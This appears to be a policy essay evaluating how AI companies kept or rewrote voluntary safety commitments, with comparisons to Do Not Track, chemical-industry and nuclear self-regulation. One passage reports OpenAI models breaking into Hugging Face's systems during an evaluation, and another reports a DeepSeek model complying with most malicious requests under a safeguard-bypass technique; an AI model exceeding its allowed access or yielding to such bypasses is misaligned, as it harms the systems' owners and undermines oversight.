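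GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt on test sites, which is the main reason to expect named companies to mostly keep promises that outsiders can check. They may not always do so, since OpenAI appears to have broken its promise about ChatGPT-User even though the breach was also visible in logs. To test this expectation fairly, researchers need to compare promises that are similarly hard to keep, because the easiest promises to check, such as publishing a document, are often also easy to keep.

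Checking safety commitments also requires evidence of what companies do. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their White House commitments using only what the companies had published. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company that protected its weights well and published nothing about it would also have scored zero.

The prediction about demanding promises rests partly on the Duke study, in which bots scored lower as the rules got stricter, though the scoring method may explain some of that. Safety frameworks make it harder to see how demanding a promise is, because the strictest duties begin only when a company declares that its model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A company could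 therefore appear to keep its most demanding promise for years by never declaring that it applied. Researchers should record a disputed threshold separately, not as compliance.

The prediction about rewriting is based on OpenAI's edit to its crawler documentation. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons between versions of its policy, so anyone can count the changes that weaken it. Many revisions only clarify the policy or add a duty, and those shouldn't count. The larger problem is that rewrites are public and breaches are often secret, so a simple count of each would favour the prediction even if it were false. Leaks, court documents and reviews with deep access would provide a stricter test.

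Two crawlers on the academic test site belonged to companies that had made no known promise. ByteDance's ignored robots.txt, while Meta's obeyed it. With so few cases, the prediction that companies without commitments behave worst is the least certain of the five. It requires only that promises correlate with good behaviour, not that they cause it. But companies without commitments tend to publish less, which could make them look worse than they are. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the same tests for dangerous abilities and safeguards on released models from both groups.

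Google's sudden progress on an opt-out after Britain's regulator stepped in is the clearest reason to expect restraint to last where an outsider can penalize companies. Companies now make some legally binding promises and some voluntary ones, so the two kinds can be compared within a single company facing the same competition. Anthropic, for example, puts its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Williams and Freund. If Anthropic weakened those duties as often and as much as equally demanding voluntary ones, the threat of a penalty would probably matter less than the crawler evidence suggests.

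## What happened to AI safety commitments when they became costly

By December 2026, leading AI companies had weakened some of their most demanding safety promises, usually by rewriting them before they had to act on them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each changed their safety frameworks so that some safeguards could depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also held back powerful models at some disadvantage to themselves, which the history of robots.txt gave little reason to expect.

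| Prediction | Result so far | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Named companies mostly keep promises that outsiders can check | Narrowly supported | Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories published a framework |
| 2. Compliance falls as a promise demands more | Mixed | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted costly delays |
| 3. Promises erode through rewriting more than through open breach | Best supported | Anthropic's changelog has more weakened promises than known breaches |
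| 4. Companies that never promised behave worst | Barely tested | A US government test of DeepSeek's models |
| 5. Restraint lasts where an outsider can impose a cost | Too early to score | California's law took effect only in January 2026 |

### Promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each. The average score was about 53%, with a range from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI.

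Because they counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, a zero may just mean silence. This matters most for the promise to protect model weights, where eleven zeros pulled the average down to 17%, since a company has good reason not to describe its security in public. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. Only five companies scored anything and none scored above 66.7%, so the average is at most 5 × 66.7 ÷ 16, or 20.8%.)

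A company's silence is better evidence of inaction when the promise was a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws. A bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so a company that has one will normally advertise it. Eight companies scored zero on this promise, and the average score was 34.4%. Every company did describe what its models can do, which also helps to market them.

Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, but companies whose models generate neither got the points automatically. The average among the other eight was 83.9%. The scorers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that contradicted it.

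The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check. METR's December 2025 list of twelve published frameworks includes those of ten of the original sixteen signatories, but none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. xAI is on the list, but it published only a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and finished in August. If xAI also counts as a failure, seven of the sixteen (44%) broke the promise. The prediction would have failed if half, or eight companies, had broken it.

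Other disputes were about whether a promise applied at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and 22 days later published a short model card, the document that reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through safety checks, including by outside testers. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

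Both explanations resemble the argument that ChatGPT-User is not a crawler. The company leaves its promise in place but decides that the promise doesn't cover the product. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro during those 22 days, whatever Google called the release, so anyone relying on the promise would reasonably have expected the card.

Anthropic has so far met a more regular deadline. In February 2026 it promised to publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from its models, every three to six months. It released the first report with the new policy on 24 February. The second, at 186 pages, came out on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

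### Holding back a model

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic was withholding a model that was ahead of its competitors' models. About two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

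This restraint was costly, but it is hard to identify a promise that required it. The policy Anthropic had adopted in February set thresholds for four kinds of danger: two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It had none for hacking. The Mythos decision is therefore evidence that a company may hold back without a specific promise, but it provides little evidence about whether companies keep the promises they make.

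OpenAI faced a more direct test that summer. Its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's framework. OpenAI had promised safeguards for models at that level during development, before any release.

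On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could have put off its most demanding duties by not making this declaration.

The declaration came with new monitoring that adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If every job needs a fifth more computing, the same chips do about 17% less work (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2). OpenAI says it also stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time while it improved its safeguards, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

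But OpenAI had reasons besides its framework to slow down. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The pause is consistent with OpenAI keeping its promise, but also with simple alarm.

The evidence from OpenAI's staffing is less reassuring and less certain. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

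These cases and Anthropic's training delay in November count against a simple version of the prediction, in which companies abandon every promise that becomes very burdensome. They don't refute it, because no independent judges rated in advance how burdensome each promise would be, and Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise of all, its commitment to pause when its safeguards fell behind.

### How three frameworks came to depend on rivals

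The clause that critics quote most often comes from Anthropic's first policy, in 2023. Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. This condition depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, not on whether a competitor had paused.

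In February 2026 Anthropic divided its policy into plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. It put the stronger safeguards in the recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It retained a promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. Under the same promise, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

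Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. First, it had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but results often fell into a "zone of ambiguity", too uncertain to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Here it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

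Anthropic considered keeping the old wording and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that any company could meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Rewriting the policy openly was more honest and gave outsiders an accurate idea of what Anthropic would do. But the promise to pause was useful mainly because it would bind the company in these conditions, when competition was intense and governments were not helping.

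OpenAI had added a clause about rivals ten months earlier. Its original 2023 framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to "medium" or lower, regardless of what anyone else had released. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so:

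- It would confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed.
- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The argument for the clause is partly reasonable. If a model that helps people make a weapon is already freely available, withholding a second one protects fewer people. But OpenAI judges whether it has met its own conditions, and a rival with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's relaxed safeguards to justify relaxing its own. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the update included Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. It also reports that the update made previously mandatory testing for the spread of disinformation optional.

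Google DeepMind moved in the same direction. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, it planned to pause deployment or development, or add other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies have them. In September 2025 it strengthened the framework in other ways, adding a threshold for models capable of large-scale manipulation and safety reviews before some large-scale internal uses.

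| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Put a model on hold or add precautions if safeguards are not ready (May 2024) | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols (February 2025) |
| OpenAI | Deploy only if safeguards bring the risk to "medium" or lower (December 2023) | May adjust requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
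| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (September 2023) | Promises delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals (February 2026) |

Three companies wrote similar exceptions into their frameworks within about a year and gave similar reasons. This is what one would expect if a promise puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its competitors don't make it too. Four rivals took on a mild duty together in the shared training opt-out of October 2026. The framework exceptions instead let each company excuse itself from a demanding duty, and the companies made no agreement to replace it.

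### Counting what Anthropic changed

Anthropic logs revisions to its policy in more detail than most companies do, which makes a rough count of weakened promises possible. The table below draws on the changelog in version 3.4 and leaves out changes that only clarify the text.

| Version | What became weaker | What became stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; specific testing rules became general ones; signs of autonomy prompt more tests instead of automatic safeguards; one protection against copying models removed | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; new reports on abilities and safeguards |
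| 2.1, March 2025 | No longer promises to define the next safety level's tests ahead of time | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause now depends on rivals | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | An oversight trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
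| 3.4, July 2026 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Must disclose when it redacts a public report |

That makes eight weakened promises, compared with five known breaches. Anthropic listed four of the breaches in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, and judged that all four posed minimal risk. It disclosed the fifth in the August 2026 Risk Report, an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. It had not noticed the gap earlier.

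The prediction about rewriting narrowly passes this test, since breaches did not outnumber weakened promises. Someone else might reasonably count seven changes or ten. The count also omits breaches that nobody has discovered or disclosed, and it gives a test that was three days late the same weight as the loss of the promise to pause.

Anthropic responded to one of its four 2024 breaches by changing its practice, and began tracking gaps in how thoroughly it tested models. In the other three cases it changed the rule. After finishing a round of tests three days late, for example, it extended the permitted interval from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval produced rushed tests, which may well be true. But a company that tends to respond to breaches by changing the rules will have a cleaner record each year without necessarily becoming safer.

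In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It made this change eight days before it first had to apply the standard to a model. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. Even if that explanation is correct, Anthropic never had to meet the stricter standard before relaxing it.

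OpenAI seems to have broken its promise about ChatGPT-User and robots.txt for some time before withdrawing it. Anthropic, by contrast, gave up its promise to pause before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. It wrote in February 2026 that the situation that worried it, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, "has not yet arisen".

### A threshold that Anthropic reached

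The most closely watched threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns automated AI research. If AI systems can greatly speed up building better AI systems, every other danger may arrive sooner. In February 2026 Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Crossing it can trigger the promises about delay and the requirement for a full outside review.

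Anthropic then revised the definition twice in five months. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI abilities as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose progress from other sources fell by half, and AI tools then doubled the field's speed. AI would account for half of the progress, but this would not meet the July definition because the overall pace would be the same as before.

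Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement but has found that hard to define. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says he expects companies to modify thresholds their models technically cross.

METR, whose reviewers had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 report, then looked at the evidence from inside the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. It also published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the public report. METR had no legal power, but it had got Anthropic to revise its safety argument.

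For the August report, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, and it thought passing two was plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have shown readers more clearly how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

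On 5 November METR published its own estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold.

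That week Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Whatever the purpose of the July revision, Anthropic still made this declaration four months later, which is evidence against the view that a company will always move a threshold to avoid meeting it.

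Anthropic may have had reasons other than its safety policy to make the declaration. A company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks lawsuits and penalties, but no outsider can punish Anthropic for misjudging its own threshold. METR's assessment had also just made a denial harder to sustain. Whatever the reason, the declaration came when outsiders had both information and some power over the company.

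Outsiders still had much less information than METR did. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the danger worse. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing why METR reached them. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

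The terms of METR's access have at least become clearer. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not use the veto and redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR could tell readers whether any redactions mattered to its findings, but it still had access only because Anthropic had invited it.

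### Companies that promised less

There is very little evidence on whether companies without commitments behave worse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, reported on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not signed the Seoul commitments. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

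The gap is large, but the lack of a promise may not explain it. DeepSeek had joined other Chinese companies in a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024, so it is not a clear example of a company that promised nothing. It also publishes its models' weights, which makes safeguards harder to maintain. And an American government body has an interest in showing that American models are better.

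xAI is an example on the other side. It signed at Seoul and still released Grok 4, then its most capable model, in July 2025 without a published safety report. The model card followed about six weeks later, nearly twice as long as Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wang and colleagues can't test the prediction, because all sixteen companies they scored had signed the White House commitments. The seven companies that signed first scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in the second round scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, signing early was a sign of how a company already operated and may not have changed what it did.

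### The first laws

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may not punish employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

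A duty to publish a report by the time of deployment would have focused the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether its release counted as deployment. Under the law, giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment, so a company could still try calling a release experimental. That claim would be hard to defend for a model in a consumer app, and a state attorney general could now contest it.

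The law penalizes a developer for breaking the promises in its framework but lets it change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. In the simple model, the law raises the loss *L* from breaking a promise, but a company that expects to fall short can avoid that loss by weakening the promise first. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the full set of duties. If the law works, it will probably be more because companies dislike being publicly found in violation than because of the fine.

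New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million. No developer can have been punished under it yet, though companies may already be preparing for it.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires more. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models before releasing it. They also arrange outside evaluations in many cases and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers under the law behind the Code. The AI Office, unlike the public, can see unredacted documents, so companies can't easily use redactions to hide a weak argument from it.

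Anthropic credits frameworks like its own with helping to shape all three of these measures. If it is right, the voluntary promises had an effect whether or not the companies kept them. California's lawmakers could more easily require safety frameworks because companies had already shown they could write them.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that explains how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. Its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework still sets out its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

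One sensible reason for this is that a company can experiment more freely with a voluntary standard if a mistake does not break the law. But it also means that OpenAI and Anthropic can still weaken their most ambitious promises without changing the documents they wrote for regulators.

It is too soon to say whether legally required promises last longer than voluntary ones, because enforcement began less than a year ago in California and a few months ago in Europe. The evidence so far does not fit the prediction especially well, since Anthropic's six-week delay, the restricted release of Mythos and OpenAI's pause all happened without a regulator ordering them. But those episodes lasted weeks or months, and the prediction is about restraint that lasts for years.

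### Companies that ask for laws

Some leaders of these companies want governments to impose binding rules on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. It might also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. It argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

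David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The worry is well founded in general, because a company with thousands of employees can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand a two-month wait more easily than a new competitor can. Companies that help write the rules may also choose ones they already meet.

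But a company would also ask for binding rules if it sincerely wanted to be careful and couldn't manage it alone. All three frameworks now include a request like this, so the request alone doesn't show a company's motive. The details of a proposal reveal more. A rule that delays only companies with the strongest models mostly burdens the leaders, whereas a costly licence for every developer would mostly burden newcomers. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the first. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. OpenAI's proposal, however, leaves open the exact threshold and how a company would pass the first check, and a company could use those details to shape a rule in its own favour.

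*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
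| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to replace company promises with outside control, because government evaluators, unlike METR, would not need an invitation. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, federal law would have left companies largely to police themselves until the middle of 2028.

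## How voluntary rules fared in other industries

Voluntary rules in three other industries worked best when informed outsiders could check whether companies followed them and punish those that didn't. Most websites ignored Do Not Track, a browser signal much like robots.txt. California gave its successor legal force, and compliance rose but remained far from complete. American chemical companies that joined a safety programme without penalties cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out. Nuclear utilities, which a government regulator also oversees, inspect one another's plants. Their safety record has improved, though it is unclear how much the inspections contributed.

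### Asking websites not to track

Do Not Track is a short line, `DNT: 1`, that a browser can add to each page request to tell the website that the user doesn't want to be tracked. Like robots.txt, it is simple and can't stop anyone who ignores it, but the request comes from the visitor instead of the website.

*The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020) recounts that researchers built a prototype of the Do Not Track signal in 2009, and that Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome all supported it by November 2012. The search company DuckDuckGo found in 2018 that about 23% of American adults had it switched on, but the vast majority of websites ignored it. Reddit, Twitter, Medium and Pinterest were among the few well-known sites that honoured it. Twitter stopped in May 2017, and Reddit had stopped by 2020. Both companies said the industry had never agreed on how websites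 should respond to the signal.

Robots.txt had a much better start than Do Not Track. Most robot operators on Koster's mailing list had accepted the format before he announced it, and search companies gained from good relations with websites. Do Not Track came from privacy researchers, and two years after the prototype, no advertising network had agreed even to look for the signal.

In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, formed a group to work out the details of Do Not Track. The group had trouble agreeing on what "tracking" meant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, wanted to let a newspaper remember which of its own articles someone had read, but to stop an advertising company from linking that person's visit to the newspaper with their visit to a shoe shop's website. It also made an exception for companies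 that measure a website's traffic. Advertisers objected, and their main alliance eventually left the talks, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

Microsoft gave opponents another argument in May 2012 by deciding to turn the Do Not Track signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. The signal was supposed to express a deliberate choice, and websites could no longer tell whether a user had made one. Shoptet's default setting caused the same confusion about AI training opt-outs. But Microsoft's decision probably wasn't the main reason Do Not Track failed, because advertisers hadn't agreed to the signal before 2012 and still didn't after Microsoft removed the default in April 2015.

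The advertisers had little reason to agree, because honouring the signal would have cost them revenue and ignoring it carried no penalty. Arvind Narayanan, a privacy researcher who took part in the talks, said they could have succeeded only if failing to agree had been worse for the industry than agreeing, according to Secure Privacy, which sells consent software.

### The same request with a law behind it

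Global Privacy Control is a browser signal that asks websites not to sell or share the visitor's personal information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, describes it as a successor to Do Not Track that worked because regulators can enforce it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California treated ignoring the signal as a violation of its privacy law. Colorado followed with a similar requirement in 2024.

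Compliance rose sharply when California's revised privacy law took effect in January 2023. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found that, among roughly the 25,000 most popular websites, 235 honoured the signal in November 2022 and 715 did two months later. The timing suggests that the law mattered, although the study did not compare these websites with similar ones that the law didn't cover. Growth then slowed, and by November 2023 the number was 814, or 27% of the 2,987 websites that offered some way to opt out. Some websites had meanwhile removed the opt-out links from their home pages, and most of those did not replace them.

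Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, studied websites that appeared to sell or share personal information. About a third of these recorded a visitor's opt-out status in at least one of four standard forms. In April 2024, 45% of that third (1,620 of 3,566) registered the opt-out in every form they used, almost the same share as four months earlier. The researchers checked the recorded status, not what happened to the data afterwards, so the results don't show that the other 55% sold the visitor's data or that the 45% stopped selling it.

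The privacy firm webXray reported worse results in 2026 after visiting more than 7,000 popular websites from a Californian internet address with the signal switched on. Google still tracked the visitor in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026). Google replied that the audit misunderstood its products. Microsoft said it needs some cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser, for purposes other than advertising. As with robots.txt, the violation rate depends on how a violation is defined.

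California has become stricter. The Record's *Big Tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that Disney was fined $2.75 million in February 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) reports that FedEx agreed in November to pay $2.975 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals. Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million a week later.

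These are small sums for companies of that size, and webXray estimates that fining every website it caught could bring in billions, so most offenders have evidently paid nothing. The orders that come with the fines may matter more, because some of them take away what the company gained by disobeying, which a fine may not do. FedEx and Hertz must now test every quarter whether their opt-outs work. The clothing company Filson must stop passing data from Californians' devices to advertising companies until it can certify that it complies, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

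Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the agency also voted in August 2026 to begin writing rules that name Global Privacy Control as a valid signal. From January 2027, browsers in California must offer an easy way to send such a signal.

### Chemical companies without an "iron fist"

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

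The programme left companies to set their own targets. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association, but nobody outside had to check them. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

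King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care made its members cleaner. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which larger factories have had to report their emissions since 1987, to follow 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies until 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members at any one time, and they owned about a third of the plants.

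Some chemicals can do far more harm per ton than others, so King and Lenox weighted each by the smallest spill the government requires companies to report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the first counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

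Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large companies, those with well-known names and those in dirtier lines of business. The crawler studies found the opposite pattern, with operators that had promised to obey robots.txt scoring better than those that had declined. This may be because some broken promises are easier to prove than others. A site owner can detect GPTBot fetching a page that robots.txt closes to it, but a chemical company that emitted more than its peers had not broken any rule in the pollution code. King and Lenox suggest that membership could work as a "smoke screen" that made dirty companies look like clean ones.

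The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a company's own falling emissions would have been misleading evidence that the programme worked, as the comparison with non-members shows. The table gives the change in the yearly rate of improvement after Responsible Care began, calculated from King and Lenox's estimates. Their fixed-effects models compare each company or plant with its own record in other years, which removes lasting differences between companies or between plants.

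| Estimate | Non-members | Members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies, basic model | +10.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Companies, fixed effects | +11.9 points | +1.1 points |
| Plants, basic model | +13.1 points | +5.7 points |
| Plants, fixed effects | +19.3 points | +10.7 points |

King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before the programme. The figures for companies support this better than those for plants, which show members improving faster than before. But members gained less than non-members in all four estimates.

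The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up pollution cuts, but weaker reason to think that it slowed them. In a separate analysis of how companies and plants performed relative to their sectors, members improved significantly more slowly in the basic models, but the difference was not statistically significant once fixed effects were added. The fixed-effects estimates relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly in the early years, or improved in ways that the database doesn't cover, such as preventing accidents.

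Lenox presented follow-up work in 2002 and attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that third parties would verify, so the research was out of date.

King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes tend to have third parties to check compliance and an outside threat to discipline members. He cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise". That is encouraging, but King has a stake in the claim, and a company can have an outside auditor without emitting less. Verifying a security programme, for instance,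 does not show whether routine pollution has fallen.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. They helped INPO write its performance standards, committed to meeting them and gave it authority to pressure any member that fell short, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government body that licenses and inspects the same plants.

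INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators, some on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant. They brief its chief executive on what they found. INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade and follows up on the problems. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists blunt language, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates among the reasons the system works. He also lists confidentiality, which encourages people to speak openly about mistakes but keeps the public from seeing the grades.

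Utilities have a financial reason, as well as a reputational one, to care about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit. If the damage exceeded the insurance by $5 billion and were split equally among 100 reactors, the bill would be $50 million per reactor. Devanney, who thinks INPO does a far better job than the NRC, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

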